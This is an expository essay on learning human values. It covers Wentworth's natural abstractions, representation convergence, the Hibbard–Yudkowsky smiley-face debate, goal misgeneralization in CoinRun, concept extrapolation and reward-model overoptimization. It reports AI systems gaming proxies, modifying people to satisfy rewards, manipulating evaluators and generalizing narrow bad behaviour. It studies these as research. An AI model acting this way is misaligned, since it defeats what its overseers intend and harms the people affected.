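Wentworth used the hypothesis to ask whether AI might end up pursuing human values if developers did nothing more than keep training larger networks. In *Alignment By Default*, he estimated the probability at about 10%, reaching that figure in two steps.

The first was that networks trained to predict would end up with a simple internal representation of human values, which Wentworth thought about 70% likely. One objection is that values seem unlikely to be a natural abstraction, because evolution produced them as rules of thumb that happened to help people reproduce. Wentworth replied that trees are also a messy product of evolution, yet "tree" is still a good summary of everything about one tree that is relevant to other trees far away. He thought it obvious that "human" is also a natural abstraction, and expected people to have values in roughly the way that trees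 have branching patterns.

The other step was that later training would make the system act on that representation, which Wentworth thought was 10–20% likely if the representation existed. Suppose people rate how well an agent cleans up their disks. Their ratings are only a proxy for what they value, because they don't notice every lost file, and a good enough learner will end up modelling the ratings, including the mistakes. But if the ratings are noisy and the system already has a simple representation of what people value, the easiest way to score well may be to use that representation as a proxy for the ratings.

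For this to work, the ratings have to be good enough to point towards human values but too poor to reveal how the raters go wrong. Wentworth warned that no such window may exist, and an example shows why it might be narrow. Suppose that "files the owner values" and "losses the rater notices" predict different ratings in 6% of cases, and that the actual ratings match "losses the rater notices" in two-thirds of those. After 200 ratings, that is about 8 cases out of 12, which a learner might reasonably put down to chance. After 100,000, it is about 4,000 out of 6,000, which no competent learner would miss, so more data of the same kind makes the outcome worse.

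Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives between 7% and 14%, consistent with his overall estimate of 10%. He halved that estimate for the long run because the first aligned system would also have to design its successors well. He thought the most likely failure was that training would produce a system that only appeared to do what people wanted. He also doubted that researchers would recognize a representation of human values if they found one, because nobody knows what kind of mathematical object to look for.

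People often quote Wentworth's 70% without saying what claim it was for, and he later described the claim differently. In a comment, he said it was that the inputs to human values, meaning the things humans care about, are natural abstractions. By then he would have given that at least 85%, but he was less certain that values themselves are natural abstractions. The original post was about a simple representation of "human values", so the 85% is for a more modest claim and doesn't show that he became more confident in the original one. Liberty, for example, could be an input that nearly everyone has a concept of. A system might learn that concept without learning how much safety people would give up for a little more liberty.

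### Do different networks learn the same things?

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations move towards a single shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. This resembles Wentworth's convergence claim, but it concerns the similarity of networks to each other, not to people.

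Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models tended to match vision models more closely in which items they represented as similar. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turned each image into a list of numbers, and a language model trained without images did the same for each caption. For every item, they found the ten nearest images according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, and counted how many items were on both lists. They scored each pair of models by the average fraction of the lists that overlapped, which would be about 0.01 for unrelated models.

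The scores were modest. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, reran the test with one vision model and one language model and got 0.135, meaning the two models agreed on average on about 1.35 neighbours out of ten. That is well above chance but far from a shared picture of the world.

Comparing large and small models also poses a statistical problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when the representations being compared are unrelated. Wider networks use more numbers to represent each item, which is enough to raise some of these scores. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A model with 32 layers and another with 24 give 768 pairs,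 any of which could match well by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, then repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best match. They counted only similarity above what shuffled data would normally produce.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the overall layout of the two representations, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. The models increasingly agreed about which items are close to each other, but not about the distances between them. Results can depend heavily on choices like these. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), calibration reversed one trend for the LLaMA-1 language models, from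 0.68 to −0.85.

Koepke and colleagues raised a more damaging doubt, which is that vision and language models may share neighbours only because the collection is small. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both models will pick it. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items and still compared ten neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so high agreement was still possible at that size. When the comparison instead covered the nearest 1% of items, agreement between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew.

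Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues generated increasingly long descriptions of images, and agreement improved only until the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the finer distinctions within them differently.

They also found that recent language models no longer followed the upward trend when capability was measured with tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement with a vision model and scores on MMLU, a broad exam, was 0.46 with Wikipedia's captions and 0.66 with careful captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut the careful captions to a tenth of their length.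 Better captions therefore restore the trend, but the doubt about fine detail remains, because Herbst and colleagues also compared ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Both results suggest that stronger language models match vision models better on broad categories, but nobody seems to have found the same for finer distinctions yet.

An agent that has to keep its impact low must often make fine distinctions. Any broad category would group a wedding video with a test clip of the same hall, recorded an hour earlier to check the light. An agent could correctly classify both as "home videos" and still delete the wedding video instead of the test clip.

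Even the broad agreement may not come from the structure of the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but asks what the models are converging towards. People took the photographs and wrote the captions. They photograph brides much more often than carpets, so two models could agree because both learned from a record of what people notice. That would weaken the claim that any intelligent system would end up with these concepts, but it would matter less for the safety of systems that learn from human data.

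### Comparisons with people, and concepts people lack

Comparing models with people tests whether models acquire human concepts more directly than comparing models with each other. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models' internal representations with data from classic psychological studies of how people categorize things. The models grouped items into broad categories much as people do, but were much worse at capturing finer structure, such as people's sense that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people compress information less than models do, which is less efficient but preserves more nuance. However, the study used representations of individual words, and a model may draw distinctions in the context of a paragraph that don't appear in its representation of "penguin" alone.

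Vision and language models therefore match each other in coarse structure but not in fine detail, and so do language models and people. This mismatch is still much smaller than the one described in *AGI Ruin*. In point 33, which Wentworth quotes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky claimed that an AI doesn't think in the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He gave the example of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and argued that nobody knows what it is thinking, partly because its numbers are unreadable and partly because whatever lies behind them probably wouldn't translate well into human thought.

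Wentworth gives a 10–20% probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien concepts. In that case, he writes, a 99% probability of doom would seem reasonable to him, and he would expect AI systems' concepts to become more alien as the systems became more powerful. In his reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky took a milder position than in point 33, saying that the largest differences would be in reflective concepts.

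The clearest example of an AI system learning concepts that people lacked comes from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without using human games. Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that did not appear in human play, then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions of the same kind.

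Both sides can cite this result as evidence. AlphaZero had learned chess concepts that humans had not found in centuries of play, as one would expect if different learners find different concepts. But the grandmasters learned some of these concepts from examples, so those were unfamiliar but comprehensible. The study was also more likely to find comprehensible concepts, because Schut and colleagues showed the grandmasters only those that they had already taught to another program.

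The main danger in point 33 is that human concepts would be missing or subtly wrong in an AI system, not that the system would have extra ones. A system could learn thousands of concepts about protein folding that no person has and still learn that a wedding can't be filmed again. AlphaZero is a poor guide to this danger, because representing people wouldn't have helped it win board games, whereas it helps a language model predict nearly every page of its training text.

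### From trees to values

Very little of the convergence evidence bears directly on concepts such as goodness, because images and captions are about visible things. Herbst and colleagues found that a language model's agreement with a vision model rose with its score on ARC, a set of school science questions (correlation 0.73), but had no significant relation to its score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. They suggest that this is because pictures and text share knowledge about the world but not much mathematics. Pictures also convey less about cruelty than about trees, since a photograph of a birthday party, for example, doesn't show who wasn't invited.

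Wentworth's formal account is awkward to apply to values. A tree affects distant things through its shade, its seeds and the light it reflects, and the concept "tree" summarizes all of this. The wrongness of an act affects distant things mostly through people who complain about it or punish it. The summary that best predicts those effects is something like "what people would condemn if they found out", or even "what people do find out about and condemn". If an accountant steals from a charity and nobody ever notices, a system that predicted only behaviour would lose almost no accuracy by treating the theft as ordinary bookkeeping.

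A model can learn the difference between doing wrong and getting caught better from text than from behaviour. Novelists describe a thief's guilt over a theft that no other character discovers. Philosophers argue about undetected crimes, and people write about what they would think of an act if they knew all the facts. To predict such passages well, a model has to separate wrongness from getting caught, at least as the writers do.

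One commenter on Wentworth's post about Yudkowsky also argued that people are enough like agents pursuing goals that modelling them that way saves a lot of calculation. The commenter was less confident but suspected that a good predictor would also represent how those goals will change, much as an adult watching a young cousin grow up can guess what the cousin will care about later.

Wentworth doubts that values are natural abstractions mainly because they differ so much between cultures. People who have never seen snow lack the concept, but he expects they would recognize snow as a distinct thing as soon as they saw it. Values seem different, because someone who grows up where people fight duels over insults and then moves to a place where people ignore them may come to understand the local view fully without ever agreeing with it.

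This suggests that people's many systems of value could each be fairly natural, as patterns in how particular people talk and act, even if no single natural concept of goodness unites them. That fits the training objective, which rewards a system for learning separately what "responsible" means to a tobacco company and to a cancer charity. A large language model would then contain many representations of goodness, including what most people would approve of, what a particular user would approve of, what sounds good in a press release, and what people would endorse after long reflection. These agree in most ordinary cases, so only an unusual case would show which one a system is using. A developer who wants the system to use a particular one has to single it out, usually by giving the system examples.

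## Learning happiness from examples

Bill Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for computer graphics researchers, set out an early plan for teaching machines a human concept through examples. Hibbard wanted future machines to love people. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this recognizer permanently into much more intelligent machines, where it would reinforce behaviour that made people happy and discourage behaviour that made them unhappy. Post-training with a reward model follows much the same two steps, although the reward model usually learns from human judgements of text.

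Hibbard preferred examples to rules because he thought rules were inevitably ambiguous. He worried that a machine bound by rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would search them for loopholes, like a very clever lawyer. He also warned against reducing a machine's values to one number. If the number were average human happiness, for example, the machine might learn behavior that caused the deaths of unhappy people.

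### Telling things apart and sorting them

In a 2006 draft chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky used this plan as an example of failure. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would put a tiny smiley face in the same category. If it did, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) with that recognizer might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) answered in an email, *Re: Two draft papers*, that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than a human. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he added that Yudkowsky's AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

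Yudkowsky (2006) replied in the same email exchange that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as a person would. Any system can tell a molecular smiley face from a human smile, because the two images have different pixels. But nothing in either image shows whether it is a positive example of happiness. A person can tell a penguin from a robin and still count both as birds. An AI could likewise register every difference between the smiley and the human smile and still count both as happiness.

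Hibbard's original design also had engineers freeze the recognizer before they built the more intelligent machine, so a brilliant machine could have a poor recognizer. He had already abandoned this in a 2004 paper, which proposed that the machine keep learning to recognize people and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognized. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem from "happiness" to "agreement", because tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might then count as people agreeing. A recognizer that keeps learning is no better than the signal that corrects it, but it gives people a chance to correct early mistakes.

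Hibbard later conceded a different error. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that an AI reinforced for people's "long-term life satisfaction" would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the general argument to Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. His *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had cited Dewey's claim that agents trained on rewards will alter their environment to get them, whether or not this achieves what their designers wanted. He still considered the smiley-face argument mistaken, though he now called it moot.

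Even with a perfect recognizer, an AI could make the mistake that Hibbard conceded, because the modified people might be truly satisfied. Yudkowsky similarly warns in *Magical Categories*, his later essay on the dispute, that even an AI with exactly Hibbard's concept of a human smile would eventually do best by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles. Both problems come from searching for extreme cases, and are separate from whether examples can teach the concept at all.

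### Counting concepts

*Magical Categories* uses a counting argument to show why examples alone can't single out a concept. Take black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each image has 65,536 pixels, and each pixel is black or white, so

number of possible images = 2^65,536

A concept, for this purpose, is a way of sorting every possible image as positive or negative. Each image can go either way, so

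number of possible concepts = 2^(2^65,536)

Online copies of the essay often lose the superscript formatting and print these numbers as 265,536 and 2265,536. The number of images has 19,729 digits. The number of concepts is so large that its digit count alone has 19,728 digits.

Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts. Of the concepts left, half classify any given unlabelled image as positive and half as negative. A learner that considered them all equally likely would therefore do no better than a coin toss on any image it had no label for, even after a trillion labels. To do better than chance on new images, a learner needs an inductive bias, which is a tendency to favour some concepts over others before it sees any labels.

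The argument is sound, but it applies to cats as much as to happiness, and networks do learn to recognize cats. With a strong enough bias, the number of examples becomes manageable. Suppose that a learner considers only N concepts, one of which is right. It wants to be sure, with a chance of failure of at most δ, that any concept that fits all its examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same source. For this it needs about

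(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

random examples. If 1,000 bits are enough to specify each concept, N is 2^1,000, and about 70,000 examples give 99.9% confidence of an error rate no higher than 1%.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that the learner's bias may not match what the trainers have in mind. He imagines an AI that trains on pictures of smiles, frowns, cats and boats and later encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. The training pictures fit a concept that includes the molecular smileys just as well as one that excludes them. People who exclude them are drawing on what they want the AI to do. If the same people were classifying paintings, they might well count the Mona Lisa's painted smile as a smile.

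### Happy or smiling

A smaller example shows what it takes for labels to separate two concepts. Suppose that a learner considers only "is happy" and "is smiling". It starts out treating "smiling" as 100 times as likely, because smiles are easier to detect in pixels. Its trainers mean "happy". By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(labels if the concept is "happy") / P(labels if the concept is "smiling")

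A photo of someone who is both happy and smiling gets the same label under either concept, so the fraction is 1. A million such photos would leave the odds at 100 to 1 in favor of "smiling".

The odds change only when the training set includes separating cases, such as a flight attendant who smiles politely after a sleepless night, or a father who weeps with joy at his daughter's wedding. Suppose labellers get a fraction e of these cases wrong at random. If *a* of the labels fit "happy" and *b* fit "smiling", the odds for "happy" become

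(1/100) × ((1 − e)/e)^(a − b)

If 10% of labels are wrong, each label that fits "happy" multiplies the odds by 9, but if 40% are wrong, it multiplies them by only 1.5. The table gives the results if errors occur at exactly their average rate.

| Separating cases | 10% of labels wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 to 1 for "smiling" | 100 to 1 for "smiling" | 100 to 1 for "smiling" |
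| 10 | 430,000 to 1 for "happy" | 3.4 to 1 for "smiling" | 44 to 1 for "smiling" |
| 20 | over a trillion to 1 for "happy" | 8.8 to 1 for "happy" | 20 to 1 for "smiling" |
| 100 | over a trillion to 1 for "happy" | over a trillion to 1 for "happy" | 33 to 1 for "happy" |

So a few separating cases with good labels can overcome a strong bias towards the wrong concept. But real labelling errors aren't random. People who see only a photo of the flight attendant will usually mark her as happy. Suppose 1% of photos are separating cases, and labellers get 70% of those wrong but make no other mistakes. A quality check would find that 99.3% of labels were correct. Yet most labels on the separating cases would favour "smiling", so the learner would learn that concept.

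Those labels record who looks happy, so strictly speaking the learner would have found the right concept for them. *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021) defends a well-known set of photographs of Japanese women's facial expressions on the same grounds. The study behind that set modelled the expressions observers perceived and made no claim about what the women felt.

Hibbard's prediction about accuracy also seems to hold up better for recognizing expressions than for recognizing happiness. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models which take both images and text can exceed the level of agreement between experts on fine-grained emotions in synthetic portraits. It also tests eleven models on 2,052 photographs of 171 real people posing six expressions, including happiness. In that test, the right answer is the expression the person was posing, so a model could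 get a perfect score without being able to tell happy people from people pretending to be happy.

### When new cases look different

The figure of 70,000 examples holds only if new cases come from the same source as the training cases. *Magical Categories* illustrates this with a story about the US Army that Yudkowsky could never trace to its origin and that may not be true. In the story, researchers trained a network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of trees alone. The network then correctly sorted another 100 photos that they had held back, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Their test couldn't reveal this because the held-back photos had the same pattern.

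Taylor's point, that statistical guarantees lapse when new cases are easy to tell apart from the training cases, has a short proof. Let *c* be the correct concept, and let *d* be a test that detects whether a case is of the new kind. Define another concept that agrees with *c* on familiar cases and reverses it whenever *d* detects a new one. Both concepts fit every training example, but the other one is wrong in every new case. If the two kinds of case overlap, a limited guarantee survives:

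error rate on new cases ≤ error rate on familiar cases + (2A − 1)

Here A is the accuracy of the best possible detector on an equal mix of the two kinds. If the detector does no better than chance, A is 0.5 and the guarantee carries over in full. If it is right 55% of the time, the error rate may rise by up to 10 percentage points. If it is always right, the formula sets no limit on the error rate.

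This is a worst case. A learner with a sensible bias would be unlikely to pick the reversed concept, which is contrived, but it could pick "cloudy day" or "smiling", which are not. The problem is also hard to avoid with a powerful AI, because a system that can rearrange molecules will meet cases that no weaker system could have produced in training.

In some new cases, even the people who supplied the labels don't have an answer ready. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage. People disagreed about whether it was moral to end her life support. An AI could learn to sort the living from the dead perfectly on pictures from ancient Greece, where nobody was on life support. It would still have no information about whether switching off Schiavo's life support was murder, because the considerations people raised about her hadn't affected the earlier labels.

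### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes the best-known experiment on ambiguous training. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, but in training it was always at the far right, so the rewards were equally consistent with the goals "get the coin" and "go to the end". When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues an unintended goal.

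As in the smile example, cases that separated the possible goals made a large difference. The agents did much better when just 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that placing coins throughout the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make an agent pursue them anywhere.

Networks don't always drop a proxy as quickly as Bayes' rule implies they should, since a proxy that works most of the time still earns most of the reward. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then placed the cheese in larger and larger regions around the corner. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though by then they had seen many mazes where the corner was not the goal.

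Another maze test had no correct answer. Agents that had learned to go to a yellow line now had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in their training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice came entirely from their inductive bias.

### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has worked on a way for a system to notice and resolve such ambiguities. He calls it concept extrapolation, which means safely extending the concepts a system learned in training to new environments. When new cases show that the training labels fit more than one concept, the system should identify the candidates. It can then ask a person which one was meant, or act in a way that does reasonably well on all of them.

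Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong pursued this idea, released a set of images called HappyFaces to test part of it. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* explains that each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. The word always matches the face in the labelled images, but some of the unlabelled images combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". The learner has to use both sets to produce two classifiers, one based on the expression and one based on the word. If both used the word, their average accuracy would be 75%, because one would always be right and the other would be right half the time. The company's best method scored 92.5% when a tenth of the unlabelled images were mismatched.

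One commenter argued that the task mostly consists of sorting unlabelled images into four groups. Another asked what would stop contestants from cropping each image into a face and a word, and was told that this would be cheating because the contestants would be using their own knowledge of which features matter. The first commenter pointed out that anyone buying a safety system would want its engineers to use such knowledge.

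*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to the game of that name. The agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any rewards there, and came up with two possible goals. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each, which gives the agent a single bit of information. The agent then trained on the chosen goal. In tests on 50,000 levels it got the coin 71.7% of the time, compared with 65.4% for a cautious agent that pursued both goals without asking anyone, 59.1% for a standard agent and 55.5% for a policy of moving right at random. This is an improvement, but the algorithm is proprietary and the evidence comes from one game.

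A system needs few questions to find out which of many candidate concepts was meant. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough for 1,024 candidates if each answer rules out half of those remaining. It is harder to produce a list that includes the right concept. HappyFaces is an example, because the benchmark's explanation calls the classifier that looks for smiles an "emotion classifier". Someone who wanted a system to recognize happiness, but had to choose between the smile and the written word, would choose the smile and confirm the wrong concept.

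Before a mistake does serious harm, the method also needs to encounter cases where the candidates give different answers, and it needs a person who knows which answer is right. It could have found the question about Schiavo's life support but not settled it. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses whether extrapolations are unique and whether concept extrapolation is possible at all.

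### How pretrained models resolve ambiguity

The CoinRun agents were trained only on their game. Pretrained models have learned from a vast amount of human material, so we might expect them to resolve ambiguities more as people do. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* with the Stroop task, in which people see the name of a colour and have to report the colour of the ink it is printed in. People are slower and make more mistakes when the two colours differ.

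Many of the models did much worse than that. CLIP, a model that scores how well captions match an image, picked the right word in 97.8% of images where the word and ink colour conflicted, but the right ink colour in only about 20%. It was able to detect the colour. When Teker and colleagues scrambled the letters into a meaningless string, about 78% of its answers matched the ink.

Accuracy varied widely among models that answer questions in words. Kosmos-2 never gave the ink colour when asked "What color is the word in this image?", while LLaVA gave it 54.4% of the time. Clearer instructions did not reliably help. Qwen2-VL was right 60% of the time when asked simply for the ink colour, but only 31.1% of the time when also told to ignore the written word. Across nine other phrasings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%.

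These are small models by current standards, and most date from 2024 or earlier. The preference for words is also not universal. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that 37 of 43 models reported the word and the colour about equally well, and only four strongly favoured the word. But all the models did worse when the cues conflicted.

Language models also seem to differ from people when they have only a few examples. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared the two using the number game, in which a player sees a few numbers that fit a hidden concept and judges which others fit. After seeing 16, a player might guess "powers of two", "even numbers" or "numbers near 16". People switched flexibly between rules and similarity, and could generalize from a single example. The language models relied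 more on mathematical rules and needed more examples. It is unclear how far this applies to a concept such as happiness, where mathematical rules are of little use.

Experiments of this kind usually offer a choice between two answers. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022), which compared people and models on tasks with ambiguous instructions and examples, acknowledges that real ambiguity may involve any number of possible tasks, or even an infinite family. A model could choose the human answer in every such test and still differ from people over a possibility the researchers hadn't thought of.

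### What pretraining changes

In his 2006 email, Yudkowsky wrote that a neural network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way as the tank classifier if it had the same examples, and that computing power could not solve the problem. That is true if the computing power is used on the same 100 photos, but pretraining uses it on other data. A pretrained model may have been trained on examples of tanks, overcast skies, forced smiles and tears of joy long before it is given a labelled photo. Suppose it has about a million concepts that the labels might refer to. In the best case, where every label rules out half of them, 20 labels would single one out, whereas a learner with no bias would need 2^65,536 labels.

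Hibbard expected something like this. In the *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he pointed out that linguists' handwritten rules had worked poorly for processing language, while statistical learning from large amounts of real language had done better. He thought human values would likewise be easier to learn than to write down. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute that became MIRI, agreed that a machine able to destroy humanity could learn human values, but replied that knowing them would not make it act on them.

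Pretraining also weakens some of the original examples. Yudkowsky's AI had never come across a molecular smiley face while it was less intelligent than a human, but a modern language model has probably read about them many times, often in arguments that assume they are worthless. Developers can also tell such a model that they mean happiness and not smiles, which adds information that no set of photos contains.

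But pretraining only changes how likely a learner is to use each concept at the start. A pretrained model probably represents both "is happy" and "looks happy to a labeller", and labels that fit both equally well still can't distinguish them. If labellers make systematic mistakes, a model that already represents their habits may learn to use the second concept sooner. Human writing also doesn't settle some new cases. People disagree about whether someone with an implant that removed all dissatisfaction would be happy, so a model could accurately represent every side of that argument and still not identify the answer its developers wanted.

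A pretrained model's bias sometimes leads it to a human concept that its trainers didn't intend. In an interview summarized by Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, describes how training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also cause unrelated kinds. The examples fit both "behave badly in this one way" and "behave badly", and the model can learn the broader concept. According to Qureshi's summary, stronger models are more vulnerable to this.

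## Optimizing for a learned concept

A system can learn a concept well enough to classify nearly every ordinary case correctly and still go badly wrong when it searches for the case that fits the concept best. That case is rarely ordinary, so the system relies on the concept where it had the fewest examples to learn from.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for MIRI, applies this to Hibbard's plan for machines that make people happy. He plots possible outcomes on three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that appear to show positive emotion, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly all human experience lies in one small region, where such objects are about two metres tall and matter morally. Within that region, more smiling objects usually means more happy people. But the number of objects is highest far outside it, where they are tiny. The material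 in one 70-kilogram person would make seven million smiling figures of ten milligrams each, and the smallest things that can mimic a smile have little moral worth.

Soares borrows the reason from linear programming, the mathematics of maximizing a weighted sum within straight-edged limits. The maximum there is always at a corner of the permitted region, or along a whole edge including its corners. He expects the best solution to most goals to lie at some extreme of what is possible, for intuitively similar reasons. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that a system optimizing only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The analogy has limits, because a score that peaked at human size would have its maximum in the middle of the size axis. But such a score has to include size, which Hibbard's didn't.

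Soares expects added rules to help no more than they did with the Outcome Pump, because the system would take the nearest route that its builders haven't closed. The builders also can't list every axis in advance. He describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby machines.

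A pretrained model presumably represents size and moral worth, so its concept of happiness is more likely to give a variable slightly the wrong weight than to leave it out completely. The harm from a slight error depends on how hard the system searches, and researchers have measured this for reward models.

### Picking the best of n

The simplest kind of search is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n responses, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger n means more optimization pressure, but n is an awkward unit, because going from one response to ten changes far more than going from 1,001 to 1,010. Researchers usually convert it to a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected responses have moved from the ones the model would ordinarily give:

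KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of ordinary responses that the reward model scores below a given one. An ordinary response is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. Picking the best of n multiplies the probability of a response by n·u^(n−1), and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor among the selected responses. The average of log u among them is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The factor never exceeds n, so picking the best of n makes no response more than n times as likely as before.

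Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what such selection does to true quality. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion adjustable numbers stand in for people and called its scores "gold". It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, then selected responses by the proxy's score and looked at the gold score of the winners. As they selected harder, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

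best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over an unselected response. α measures how quickly selection helps at the start, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it still worked when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

This example uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only for illustration, with R measured in standard deviations of true quality. An agent draws up plans for cleaning a disk, and a reward model picks the one it scores highest.

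| Plans compared | Divergence | True gain of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |
| 5 million | 14.42 | 0.19 |
| 24 million | 15.99 | 0.00 |

The gain is largest at d = α/2β, which is 2 here and corresponds to 147 plans. With five million plans the agent does worse than it would have done with five, and with 24 million it might as well pick a plan at random. (The last two rows extend the formula beyond the range that Gao and colleagues tested.)

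In this calculation, improving the reward model enough to halve β doubles the best achievable gain and raises the number of plans at which the gain peaks from 147 to 24 million. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy models grew. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues compared response-writing models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The larger model therefore didn't seem to find the proxy's mistakes sooner, as one might expect a more capable model to do. This mildly supports the hopeful side, but the comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards.

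### Why true quality falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues use an existing classification of its causes to explain their curves. The mildest is noise. If a proxy score is true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed around zero, then a response with proxy score c has an expected true quality of

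c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 is on average only 1 better than normal. Harder selection would still never make things worse, so ordinary noise can't explain why the gold score fell.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to what the classification calls extremal Goodhart, in which selection moves beyond the range of cases where the proxy learned its concept. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to favour length and give high scores to answers that run for pages. A related problem is that length and quality may have a common cause. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

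A system could also manipulate its evaluator deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

The experiment also doesn't measure how the gold model differs from people. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten responses, the proxy picked "A sponge". From a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. From 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge (0.549 against 0.483), though most people would say the sponge is the right answer. Gao and colleagues call this kind of mismatch the main limitation of their work, and in practice it would add to the errors they measured.

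### Later work on reward models

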